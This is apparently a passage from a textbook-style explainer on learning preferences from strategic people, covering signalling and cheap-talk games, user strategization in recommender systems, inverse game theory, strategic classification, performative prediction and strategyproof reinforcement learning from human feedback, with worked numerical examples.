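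The drawback is that the pragmatic robot depends more heavily on its model of the woman. If it allows for mistakes, its conclusion again depends on its prior. With β = 10 for the woman and β = 1 for the literal robot she imagines, a block at the side raised its belief that she wants the wide shape from 25% to 99%. From a prior of 10%, the same block raises that belief only to 48%, so the robot builds the tall shape. With the lower prior, the imagined literal robot rarely builds the wide shape by mistake. A woman who wants the tall shape therefore has less reason to avoid the side, which makes a block there weaker evidence for the wide shape.

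If the woman wants a shape that the designers left off the list, both robots give it a prior of zero. Bayes' rule can't raise a prior of zero, so both robots will interpret her blocks as requests for something else.

### When she is still finding out what she likes

The teachers in these experiments knew what they had to teach before they began. Ho and colleagues told them which colours were safe, and Shafto and colleagues showed them the rectangle. A person teaching a robot at home, however, may not yet know what she wants.

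Suppose the kitchen has two new coffees, a dark roast and a light one. Exactly one of them suits the woman, but she has to drink a cup to find out which. The robot sees what she chooses but not whether she enjoys it. On the first morning she picks the dark roast at random and dislikes it, so she drinks the light roast from then on. A robot that assumes she already knows her taste, with β = 1 and a preference of one unit, first treats her choice as evidence that she prefers the dark roast, and then learns only slowly that she prefers the light.

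| Her choices so far | Belief in light: robot assumes she knows | Belief in light: robot knows she is trying them |
|---|---|---|
| dark | 27% | 50% |
| dark, light | 50% | 100% |
| dark, light, light | 73% | 100% |

The robot in the right-hand column learns her preference entirely from her switch to the light roast on the second morning. This works only if the robot is right about how she explores. If she likes to try everything once before she settles, she will have the light roast that morning whether or not she enjoyed the dark one. The robot then learns nothing from the switch, but it is still certain of her preference and is wrong half the time.

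The robot can also prevent her from finding out. If it copies her first choice and makes the dark roast every morning, she has a 50% chance of being stuck with the coffee that doesn't suit her. A robot that shares her payoff should let her try the other coffee, or make it for her, before settling on a routine.

Her exploration can teach the robot. If she stays with a coffee she likes and switches immediately from one she doesn't, a robot that expects this will know her taste by the second morning. Finding the best pair of strategies is harder than in the ordinary assistance game, because the coordinator's method for longer games relied on her having a single secret, θ, from the start. Here she learns something private with every cup, so the coordinator's rule must specify what she does after every possible history of cups she liked and disliked.

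## Learning from people whose interests differ from the learner's

So far, the woman has wanted the robot to know θ. Even when she was still finding out which coffee suited her, she gained nothing by misleading it. That changes once the robot also works for someone else. Suppose she moves into a block of flats where the tenants share a cleaning robot. The managers want it to spend its time where the dirt is, but she would like slightly more than her share, so she benefits if the robot overestimates how dirty her flat is.

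The two equations of the circle need only one change, a separate payoff for each player:

h(θ) = the action a that maximises R(a; θ) + W_H(r(a); θ)

r(a) = the response x that maximises Σ P(θ | a) W_R(x; θ)

Learning is still circular when interests differ, and a Nash equilibrium still satisfies both equations. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that the players may randomise. But results that relied on a common payoff, such as the guarantee that repeated rounds of best response converge, no longer hold. Milli and Dragan's proof that the literal robot is the safer one to choose by mistake also fails, because some of its steps would now compare the person's payoffs and others the robot's.

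### Separating, pooling and something in between

In a signalling game, an informed player acts first and an uninformed player responds to what the action reveals. The shared robot plays such a game each morning with one tenant who might want its only early slot. The slot is worth 3 to her if she has guests coming, which has probability 1/3, and 1 otherwise. The building gains 1 if the slot goes to a tenant with guests and loses 1 if it goes to a tenant without, because the robot could have cleaned the stairs instead. The tenant has to walk down to the lobby to ask for the slot.

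Suppose the walk lowers her payoff by 2. She then goes down only if she has guests, so the robot can grant every request. This is a separating equilibrium, in which each value of θ leads to a different action and the observer learns θ exactly.

If she doesn't mind the walk, she may as well go down every day, whether or not she has guests. The robot then still believes she has guests with probability 1/3, so granting the request is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 to the building, and the robot refuses. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which every value of θ leads to the same action, so the observer learns nothing about θ.

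At a cost of 1/2, the equilibrium is partly pooling. A tenant with guests always goes down. A tenant without guests can't always stay upstairs in equilibrium, because the robot would then grant every request and she would do better to go down. She can't always go down either, because the robot would then refuse. Instead, she goes half the time, which makes the robot's belief that a tenant who makes a request has guests (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2, and the robot grants half of the requests. Her expected benefit from going is then 1/2, equal to the cost, so she is indifferent between going and staying. The robot learns from her choice, since its belief rises to 1/2 when she comes down and falls to 0 when she stays upstairs. But the building gains nothing from this, because at a belief of 1/2 granting a request is worth as much as refusing it.

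The economist Michael Spence described this use of costly signals in 1973, with education as the signal. In a simple version, a worker produces either 1 or 2, and employers can't tell which. A year of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive one 1/2, and it teaches neither anything. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y years of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker won't get y years of education if y is above 1, and the more productive one will if y is below 2, so any threshold between 1 and 2 lets employers tell them apart.

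Education works as a signal because it costs the less productive worker more, but that cost is wasted. Even at the lowest threshold, the more productive worker keeps only about 1.5 after paying for her education. When more than half of the workers are productive, she would earn more if employers ignored education and paid everyone the average. The woman in the paperclip game also gave something up to send her signal, but the robot would have believed a free message too, since she had no reason to lie.

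### When messages are free

In game theory, cheap talk is a message that is free to send and that nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied cheap talk between an informed sender and a receiver whose interests partly conflict. They found that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible truths into intervals and in effect reports only which one contains the truth.

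We can solve the shared robot case by hand. The tenant knows how many minutes of cleaning her flat needs today, and every number from 0 to 60 is equally likely. The building's management wants the robot to spend exactly that long, and the tenant wants three minutes more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the time the robot spends and the time that side wants.

The tenant can't simply report how many minutes she needs. If the robot took her report as true, a tenant who needed 20 minutes would say 23, and if it subtracted three to correct for this, she would say 26.

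She can send vaguer messages, however. Suppose she says "a little", "some" or "a lot", and each message covers one interval. The robot responds with the average of the interval, since that minimises its expected squared error. At the cutoff between two intervals, she must be indifferent between the two messages, so the time she wants must lie halfway between the robot's two responses. If the cutoff is c and the intervals on either side have widths w₁ and w₂, the responses are c − w₁/2 and c + w₂/2. The point halfway between them is c + (w₂ − w₁)/4, and she wants c + 3. Therefore

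w₂ − w₁ = 12

and each interval is 12 minutes wider than the one below it. With three intervals, w + (w + 12) + (w + 24) = 60, which gives w = 8.

| Message | What her flat needs | What the robot spends |
|---|---|---|
| "a little" | 0 to 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| "some" | 8 to 28 minutes | 18 minutes |
| "a lot" | 28 to 60 minutes | 44 minutes |

A tenant who needs exactly 8 minutes wants 11, which is 7 away from both 4 and 18. One who needs 28 wants 31, which is 13 away from both 18 and 44. The intervals get wider towards the top because tenants only want to exaggerate, so the robot has more reason to doubt a large request.

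A fourth interval won't fit, because the widths would have to satisfy 4w + 72 = 60, which makes w negative. If we measure time in hours, the bias is b = 1/20 and the cutoffs are 2/15 and 7/15. In general, each interval is 4b wider than the last, so N intervals take up at least 4b(0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)) = 2bN(N − 1), and they fit only if this is less than 1. With b = 1/20, N(N − 1) must be below 10, so at most three intervals fit. Two intervals fit only if b is below 1/4, or 15 minutes, and if b is at or above that, the robot learns nothing from her messages.

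| Extra time she wants | Most messages that carry information | Robot's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 3 | 7.6 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 10.0 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 13.2 minutes |
| 15 minutes or more | none | 17.3 minutes |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.)

There are also equilibria with fewer messages, including one in which the robot ignores her and always spends 30 minutes. Crawford and Sobel prove, under further assumptions, that before the sender learns the truth, both players expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals. They also prove that if the players coordinate on that equilibrium, the receiver does better when their preferences are more similar.

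The robot in the table knows the prior, how much extra the tenant wants and what strategy she follows, and it applies Bayes' rule correctly. A better algorithm or more computing power wouldn't help, because a tenant who needs 30 minutes sends the same message as one who needs 55. The gap between the robot's interests and the tenant's limits what it can learn from her messages. To learn more, it needs other evidence, such as a look at the carpet, or a message that is harder to send when it is false.

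The tenant is also worse off because the robot distrusts her. Her average loss is 66 in equilibrium, compared with 9 if she could commit to telling the truth. The building could also do better with a literal robot that gave every tenant the time she asked for, up to an hour. She would ask for three minutes too many, so the robot would never be off by more than three minutes. But this isn't an equilibrium, because a robot that knew she was exaggerating would do better to subtract three minutes. The literal rule works only if the building can commit the robot to it in advance.

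### A music player with two stories

Recommendation systems are the best source of evidence on how people treat a machine whose interests only partly match theirs. A video app's users and the company behind it both benefit from good recommendations, but the company earns money from the time users spend watching, while users want to enjoy that time and perhaps stop at a sensible hour.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people change their behaviour to influence what a system will recommend. In their model, a naive user responds to each song in whatever way she enjoys most at that moment, while a strategic user chooses the behaviour with the highest total payoff over all the songs to come, given what she believes about the algorithm. The experiment varied how users thought the algorithm worked and whether it would recommend anything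 to them later, neither of which would affect a naive user's behaviour.

The researchers built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping, and recruited 750 people. After excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually, they analysed data from 657. They told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like.

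The participants then listened to music for two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, a third were told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The rest were told only to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. In fact, the player chose songs at random throughout, so differences in behaviour between the groups could not come from the music.

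| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected recommendations, against did not | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |
| Heard that likes count, against heard nothing | +2.9 | not significant | not significant |
| Heard that listening time counts, against heard nothing | −3.0 | not significant | not significant |

People who had heard that likes count used the two buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for people who had heard that listening time counts.

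The results for listening time were weaker. Cen and colleagues expected people who thought listening time counted to listen longer to songs they liked and skip the others sooner, which would increase the spread of listening times without changing the average. The spread increased, but not significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. People who expected recommendations spent significantly less time on each song, apparently because they were hurrying to give more feedback.

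### Were they only being helpful?

Cen and colleagues give three reasons why participants can't have changed their behavior mainly to do what they thought the researchers wanted, as people in experiments often do. First, each person heard only one account of the study's purpose, and neither account mentioned skips or other clicks, yet those changed. Second, people who heard about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less, although their instructions didn't mention those buttons. Third, the promise of recommendations affected people differently by age. Participants under 35 made 5.6 more quick skips and older participants only 1.3 more, while the older group seemed to click more on the rest of the player.

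The evidence from the promise of recommendations is fairly convincing. The evidence from the instructions is weaker, because a cooperative person who hears that listening time matters might well stop using the buttons. If people were adapting to get better recommendations, the instructions should also have had the most effect on those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong sign of this, which surprised them. They suggest that people who expected recommendations relied on likes whatever they were told, because they assumed from experience that likes count most. But people who expected no recommendations also responded to the instructions, perhaps from habit and perhaps to help the study.

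The researchers then asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to an algorithm or "hide" things from it in daily life. They had ChatGPT classify the free-text answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The 47% figure is rough, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, and the participants weren't a representative sample.

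The answers show both cooperation and concealment. One person hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up, because they love the band and wanted more punk. This is how the pedagogic woman behaves with her household robot. Another person plays videos they dislike and leaves the room so that YouTube can't work out what they want, which is an attempt to pool with other users.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicted that strategic behaviour by users, if it existed at all, would be "relatively limited" and mostly cooperative. The experiment and the survey suggest it is common. They don't show that most of it is hostile, and many participants seem to have been trying to help the algorithm learn their preferences.

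### Data from one algorithm can mislead about the next

A strategic user's response to a video depends on both the video and the algorithm observing her, but designers of recommendation systems usually assume that a user's response depends only on the video.

Cen and colleagues give the example of someone who would enjoy a cat video but fears that if she watches it, the app will show her nothing else. Suppose a cat video is worth 1 to her, each video in the usual mix is worth 2, and ten more videos will follow.

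| | Watch the cat | Skip the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm that counts watching | 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 | 0 + 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Algorithm that counts only likes | 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 | 0 + 10 × 2 = 20 |

Her tastes are the same in both rows, but she skips the cat under the first algorithm and watches it without pressing "like" under the second. If the company uses its records from the first algorithm to predict what she will watch under the second, it will be wrong, because she appears in those records to have no interest in cats. Collecting more records wouldn't help if they all came from the first algorithm.

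A trial of the new algorithm can mislead too. Cen and colleagues describe a company that tests a new algorithm and finds that users click "like" more often. Users may like the new recommendations less and be clicking more to steer the algorithm towards something else, so the increase doesn't show that they prefer the new recommendations. Even a change of wording could have such an effect, since a sentence or two about the algorithm was enough to change how often people used the music player's buttons.

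*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), the theoretical paper from which Cen and colleagues adapted their model, concludes that users' strategic behaviour undermines a platform's ability to reuse its data, for instance to train a later algorithm. This problem disappears if users behave naively, so a platform has a practical reason to make naive behaviour safe for them.

### Misleading signals without a conflict

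A platform can misread its users even when their interests don't conflict. In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) give the platform and its users the same payoff and say that their model can be framed as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with many people.

The platform first commits to a rule for turning viewing records into recommendations. In the "cold start", it then shows new users a variety of content and counts what they watch. The counts are a noisy signal of what each user set out to watch. Finally, the platform recommends one type of content to each user. A user's θ lists the probability that she will like an item of each type. In the cold start, an item she watches is worth 1 to her if she likes it and −1 if she doesn't, and skipping is worth 0.

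Haupt and colleagues compare a platform that anticipates strategic viewing with a naive one that assumes viewing records reflect users' true preferences. They prove that, under mild conditions, honest viewing stops being an equilibrium on the naive platform once users care enough about the future.

In their main example, a majority and a minority each have a favourite type of content, and both groups like mainstream content. The minority users skip the mainstream content, although they would enjoy it, because watching it would make them look like majority users. They also watch everything of their own type, including items they don't like. (Under the recommendation rule in that example, skipping would have been enough.)

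A simplified version shows how much harm this can do. Suppose 40% of users belong to the minority, and the platform shows each newcomer one video. The video is equally likely to be the majority's type, the minority's type or mainstream. The platform records only what she watches. Later recommendations are worth 2 in total if they match her group's favourite type, 1.8 if they are mainstream and 0 if they match the other group's favourite.

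If minority users skip the mainstream video, then everyone who watches it belongs to the majority, so the platform gives watchers the majority's type of video. Two-thirds of the minority and one-third of the majority have blank records. These groups are about 27% and 20% of all users, so the platform gives people with blank records the minority's type. A minority user whose first video is mainstream gets a payoff of 1 by watching it and 2 by skipping it, so she skips it, and the equilibrium holds.

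A third of the majority now get recommendations they don't want, and the later recommendations are worth 1.6 on average. The platform could have earned 1.8 by ignoring the records and recommending mainstream content to everybody. It won't find this out from its data, because minority users never watch mainstream videos. As far as the platform can tell, the minority dislikes them, and recommending them to everybody would be worth only 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08.

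Haupt and colleagues prove that users do at least as well with a platform that anticipates their strategies. But building such a platform requires knowing how many users of each kind there are and what they really like, and most of the available data comes from people who were already strategising. They suggest several partial remedies, such as promising to ignore mainstream viewing when choosing recommendations. Minority users could then watch mainstream content without affecting their recommendations, though the platform would have less evidence of what users like.

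### What TikTok users said

Haupt and colleagues based their model on a survey of 100 American TikTok users, which they ran in December 2022 and January 2023. About 60% said they did something to influence their future feed. The researchers classified 21% as deliberately watching what they wanted more of, and 17% as using explicit signals such as likes and follows.

In the same survey, nearly 30% of respondents said they would watch different things if TikTok had a private mode that didn't affect their recommendations. Ten people would watch videos they didn't want the platform to associate with them, nine would watch things they now avoid for fear of clogging their feed, and nine would explore new topics. For these people, the ordinary viewing record leaves out things they would like to see.

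Another set of questions asked which videos people would choose if they wanted more sport or less make-up in their feed. To see less make-up, most chose American football or weightlifting, and more than half of respondents said they had relied on ideas about what men and women watch. Their signals worked only if they had correctly guessed which associations the algorithm makes. The survey was small, and its respondents were older than the typical TikTok user. It also relied on self-reports, so the music experiment, which recorded behaviour, is stronger evidence that people strategise.

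### Signals aimed at other people, and at oneself

Later work has found reasons for strategic behaviour that neither study models. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reviews research on TikTok users who follow accounts and share videos partly to influence other people's feeds, so that the app doesn't suppress content about marginalised groups. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies such collective efforts as a game, and includes a survey question about whether people have ever interacted with an item to make it appear in someone else's recommendations. A "like" of this kind may be weak evidence of what the person wants to watch.

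*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) considers people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to stop their preferences from shifting too far. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher (2025) describes how this puts them in conflict with the platform. The platform earns its payoff from consumption, so it prefers passive users who watch whatever it recommends, while reactive users watch less to limit the drift in their opinions. If the platform treats every skipped video as a sign of dislike, it will misread reactive users, because they skip some videos that they expect to find persuasive.

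## Three methods for learning from strategic agents

Designers misread users who adapt to their platforms. A designer who expects this adaptation can respond in three general ways. She can treat people's behaviour as an equilibrium and infer the payoffs that would produce it. She can publish a rule that accounts for how people will respond to it. Or she can choose a rule under which people do best by being honest.

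### Working backwards from an equilibrium

A footballer shoots to his own left on 60% of his penalties. An algorithm that assumes noisily rational choice with β = 1 would estimate that shooting left is worth ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more to him than shooting right.

Inverse game theory, which infers payoffs from equilibrium play, gives a different answer. In equilibrium the kicker varies his shots only if both sides are worth the same to him, so a preference for the left can't explain the 60%. The explanation lies with the goalkeeper, who must also be willing to dive either way. Let A be what the keeper gains by diving left instead of right when the ball goes left, and B what he gains by diving right instead of left when it goes right. He is indifferent if

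0.6 × A = 0.4 × B

so A/B = 2/3. If the kicker shot left more often than this, the keeper would always dive left, and the kicker would do better to shoot right.

For example, the keeper might save 30% of left shots and 45% of right shots when he guesses correctly, and none when he guesses wrong. Either dive then saves 18% of all penalties.

The kicker's payoffs affect how the keeper dives. With these numbers, the keeper also dives left 60% of the time. If a sponsor's bonus makes a goal on the left worth 1.1 to the kicker instead of 1, the keeper dives left 71% of the time in the new equilibrium. The kicker still shoots left 60% of the time, so someone who watched only the kicker would see no change.

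Many payoffs fit the same play. The keeper could save 20% and 30% of the shots he guesses correctly, or 60% and 90%. He could also save some shots when he guesses wrong, since only the differences A and B matter. If saves were worth nothing to him, any play would fit. Ng and Russell found the same degeneracy in inverse reinforcement learning.

*Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) extends the calculation to games with many players. The equilibrium condition gives one inequality for each action a player takes and each alternative to it. If we have observed how often players take each action, the only unknowns are the payoffs, and the inequalities are linear in them. Linear programming, a fast, standard method, can then find payoffs that satisfy all the inequalities.

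Computing a Nash equilibrium from known payoffs is harder, because each player's probabilities depend on the others'. Kuleshov and Schrijvers say this difficulty may make Nash equilibrium a bad description of how people behave.

They require the values in each player's payoffs to add up to one, which excludes the all-zero solution. Observing the same players in several games narrows the remaining possibilities. Their example is a group of drivers who choose routes every day, with different roads closed on different days.

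The cat video example from the music-player researchers shows how this helps. Suppose watching the video would fill the user's feed with cat videos, each worth v to her. She skips it if eleven cat videos are worth less to her than ten videos from the usual mix, or 11v < 20, so skipping shows only that v is below 1.82. If she watches the video under an algorithm that counts only likes, we also learn that v is above 0.

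The calculation is fast only when the observer knows the structure of the game, such as which players affect which others. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that inferring the structure as well is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

### When play is only roughly an equilibrium

Real players make mistakes, so there may be no sensible payoffs for which their play is exactly an equilibrium. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, therefore work with regret, which is the most a player could gain by a consistent change, such as taking the bridge whenever he would have taken the tunnel. They require the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the observed behaviour, whatever weights the players put on time, fuel and so on. From the many predictions that meet this requirement, they choose the one with maximum entropy.

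They tested the method on seven simulated drivers who each choose one of four routes home, which gives 16,384 possible outcomes. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Counting how often each outcome occurs became more accurate than the method only after about 10,000 observations.

The method also predicted what the drivers would do after the game changed. The table compares its prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) with that of a logistic model.

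| Change | Logistic model | Method of Waugh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New highway | 4.18 | 3.09 |
| Extra driver | 4.06 | 3.48 |
| Fuel shortage | 3.50 | 3.14 |
| Roadworks | 3.35 | 2.97 |

The true behaviour would score about 2.7 and a uniform guess about 6.8. But the drivers' behaviour came from an approximate equilibrium that the researchers had computed, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with real commuters.

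The method's weak point is its assumption that people are at or near an equilibrium. If the footballer shoots left because his coach told him to, we can't infer the keeper's payoffs from the 60%. Even when the assumption holds, an estimate from a modest sample is imprecise. If he shot left 60 times in 100, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%, which puts A/B anywhere from 1 down to about 0.4.

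Recent work relaxes the assumption. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) looks for payoffs that make the observed play an approximate equilibrium, but proves its guarantees only for games with a convex form. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves that an observer can learn a player's payoffs more efficiently when the player is noisily rational than when the player is perfectly rational, presumably because noisy choices also show how strong a preference is.

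The observer can also intervene. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), a principal pays players for certain actions and sends them signals, then infers their payoffs from how they react. The players must learn from experience well enough to end up with little regret, but they don't have to be in equilibrium.

### Publishing a rule that allows for the response

If the designer can choose the rule that people will face, she may not need to work backwards from their behaviour. She can predict how people would respond to each possible rule, then commit to the one that works best given those responses. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds knowing what the first has chosen.

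*Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) applies this to tests. An institution, called Jury, publishes a rule for who passes. A person, called Contestant, can then change what Jury sees, at a cost.

Suppose applicants to a course have true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those with at least 0.5 are qualified. Coaching raises an applicant's score without making her more qualified. It costs 5 per unit of score, and passing is worth 1, so no applicant will pay to raise her score by more than 1/5 = 0.2.

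| Published cutoff | True scores that pass | Wrong decisions | Who pays for coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 and above | 20% of applicants | unqualified people, from 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 and above | none | qualified people, from 0.5 to 0.7 |

The higher cutoff makes every decision correct, but qualified applicants now bear the cost. Someone with a true score of 0.6 pays 0.5 for coaching, and someone at exactly 0.5 pays 1, the full value of passing to her. With the lower cutoff, both would have passed without coaching. Applicants spend an average of 0.1 each on coaching in both cases.

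There are two ways to measure how this harms qualified people. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts the effort they actually make, while an earlier measure, social burden, counts the effort they would need to make to pass. At a cutoff of 0.8, a person with a true score of 0.5 would need coaching worth 1.5. She gives up, so her actual effort is zero, although her social burden is high.

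The institution has to know what coaching costs, and no single cutoff is right for applicants who face different costs. Suppose some applicants pay 10 per unit, perhaps because they live far from a tutor, and so can raise their scores by only 0.1. At a cutoff of 0.7, those with true scores between 0.5 and 0.6 fail although they are qualified. Lowering the cutoff to 0.6 would admit them, but it would also admit unqualified applicants who have cheaper coaching.

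Applicants must also know the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that earlier work generally assumed applicants know it exactly, and studies what happens when they have to estimate it from examples. If everyone in our example thinks the cutoff is 0.6 when it is 0.7, those with true scores between 0.5 and 0.6 buy too little coaching, those between 0.6 and 0.7 see no need for any, and both groups fail. The cutoff made no mistakes when applicants knew it, but keeping it secret causes two-fifths of qualified people to be rejected.

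The best cutoff is easy to find when there is only one score. When people can change many things about themselves, finding the best rule is computationally intractable in general, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026). The paper defines a local optimum as a more modest goal.

### The best rule and a stable rule

Many institutions collect data under the current rule, fit a new rule to it, and repeat, without predicting how people will respond. In the coaching example, this process stops too early.

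If scores come in hundredths and the cutoff starts at 0.50, nearly everyone who scores exactly 0.50 is an unqualified person who has paid for coaching, so the institution raises the cutoff to 0.51. The same thing happens at 0.51, and the cutoff keeps rising by 0.01 at a time. At 0.60, the people who score exactly at the cutoff have true scores between 0.40 and 0.60, and just over half of them are qualified. Raising the cutoff again would reject more qualified people than unqualified ones, so the institution stops. It now wrongly passes about 10% of applicants, although it would make no mistakes with a cutoff of 0.70.

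Scores collected under a cutoff of 0.60 suggest that a cutoff of 0.70 would wrongly reject about 20% of applicants. That estimate is wrong because those applicants would have paid for more coaching if the cutoff had been 0.70.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this problem for any prediction that influences what it predicts. Write L(d, c) for the error of rule c on the data that people produce in response to rule d. Then:

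- rule c is stable if L(c, c) ≤ L(c, c′) for every other rule c′
- rule c is best if L(c, c) ≤ L(c′, c′) for every other rule c′

The first definition compares rules on data that the current rule produced, while the second compares each rule on the data that rule itself produces. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable rule produces can't refute the claim that the rule is optimal.

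A stable rule and people's best replies to it form a Nash equilibrium. Perdomo and colleagues show that the best rule is the one the institution would choose in a Stackelberg equilibrium. The coaching example has several stable cutoffs, from 0.60 to 0.70, and the highest is best. In other cases the best rule isn't stable, so an institution that adopted it would have to avoid retraining.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable rule if the data change little when the rule changes and if the measure of error is smooth and curves strongly enough around its minimum. Under these conditions, this stable rule is also close to the best one. The theorem doesn't cover the coaching example, because the number of wrong decisions isn't a smooth measure of error. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below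 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who retrains will forecast 1, 0, 1, 0 forever.

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that stable rules can be far from the best. They identify cases where an institution can search for the best rule directly.

The best rule in this sense is best only for the forecaster. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the stable forecast for heads is 64%, and heads comes up 64% of the time. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 75%, although heads then comes up only 67.5% of the time. Exaggerating lowers the error because a more extreme forecast makes the outcome more predictable. Similarly, a bank that charges risky borrowers more may push some of them into default, so its forecasts could become more accurate at the borrowers' expense.

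### Committing in order to learn

Commitment is also useful when both sides want the same thing. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study an assistance game in which the robot commits to a strategy at the start of each episode. The person sees the strategy and responds, and the robot learns from her response. By choosing its strategy, the robot in effect designs the environment she acts in.

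Suppose a woman likes coffee best and water least, and a robot needs to learn where tea falls between them. Give coffee a value of 1, water 0 and tea t. If she can have any drink she likes, she takes coffee every morning and the robot learns nothing about t. But the robot can commit to offering only tea or a covered cup that contains coffee half the time and water otherwise. If she takes the tea, t is above 1/2. By changing the odds each morning, the robot can halve the remaining range, so after five mornings it knows t to within 1/32. The drawback is that she would rather have had coffee on those mornings.

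In one simulation, a person moves a cart around a 7 × 7 grid to collect three rewards that only she can see. The robot unlocks two doors at a time, so its strategy determines the maze she has to cross. After a few episodes with different mazes, the robot lost much less reward than one that had learned from a single maze. When the simulated person was noisily rational, the robot also learned more from seeing her in new mazes than from seeing her again in the old one.

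Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the robot can create any environment it likes, there is a single strategy that would reveal the person's whole reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. The robot doesn't know in advance which strategy this is, but it can use the result to check a guess. Few real robots have that much control over a person's surroundings. The person's mistakes also make it harder for the robot to choose a commitment. The usual planning methods rely on there being a strategy that is best from every starting position, and there may not be one when the person is noisily rational.

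### Making honesty the best reply

Three housemates are setting the brightness of the hall light on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ideal settings are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and each wants the result as close as possible to her own. The light uses the average of the settings they report. If all three report honestly, it settles at 0.53. The housemate who wants 0.9 can raise this to 0.57 by reporting 1, and the one who wants 0.2 can lower it by reporting 0. In equilibrium they report 0, 0.5 and 1. The light ends up at 0.5, a reasonable setting, but two of the three reports are false.

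If the light is set to the median (the middle report), it settles at 0.5 and nobody can gain by lying. The housemate who wants 0.9 can report anything above 0.5 without changing the result, and if she reports less than 0.5, the light gets dimmer. The median rule is strategyproof, meaning that honesty is at least as good as any lie, whatever the others report. Because no housemate has to guess what the others will say, the rule avoids the circularity.

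But the median ignores how far away the other ideals are. If two housemates want 0.2 and one wants 1, the median is 0.2. The squared distances from their ideals then sum to 0.64, compared with 0.43 for the average.

Companies face a similar problem when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, because raters who want to influence the model may not compare its outputs honestly. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study k raters with different reward functions, each of whom can label a fixed set of pairs as though she had some other reward function. The designer wants the model with the highest average reward across the raters. (The lead author is the same as in the maze study.)

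They show that two existing methods for learning from diverse raters are not strategyproof. One of their examples has two raters and two possible answers. Say rater 1 cares only about brevity and rater 2 only about detail.

| | Brevity | Detail | Worth to rater 1 | Worth to rater 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Answer B | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

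If both are honest, the method picks A. But rater 1 can pretend to dislike detail as much as she likes brevity. Her labels then make A look worth 0 to her and B worth 3/4, so the apparent totals are 1/2 for A and 3/4 for B. The method picks B, which gives her 1/4 more and the other rater 1/2 less than A would. In the worst case, a single strategic rater among many can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

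Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method, which prevents this completely, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, that is 10%. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. The average reward can then be low because that voter's favourite may suit nobody else, or both options may be bad.

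### A median for raters

To do better than this, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and accept a rule that is only approximately strategyproof. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights on the features of an answer from her comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. Take the median weight for each feature separately, for every combination of weights within those margins.
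4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The extra assumption is that the designer can set each feature of the model's answers independently. The algorithm then raises a feature as far as possible if the median weight on it is positive, and lowers it as far as possible if the median weight is negative. Apart from estimation error, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature, in which an honest rater votes for the direction she prefers.

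Brevity and detail don't satisfy this assumption, because in practice more of one means less of the other. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the example with answers A and B.

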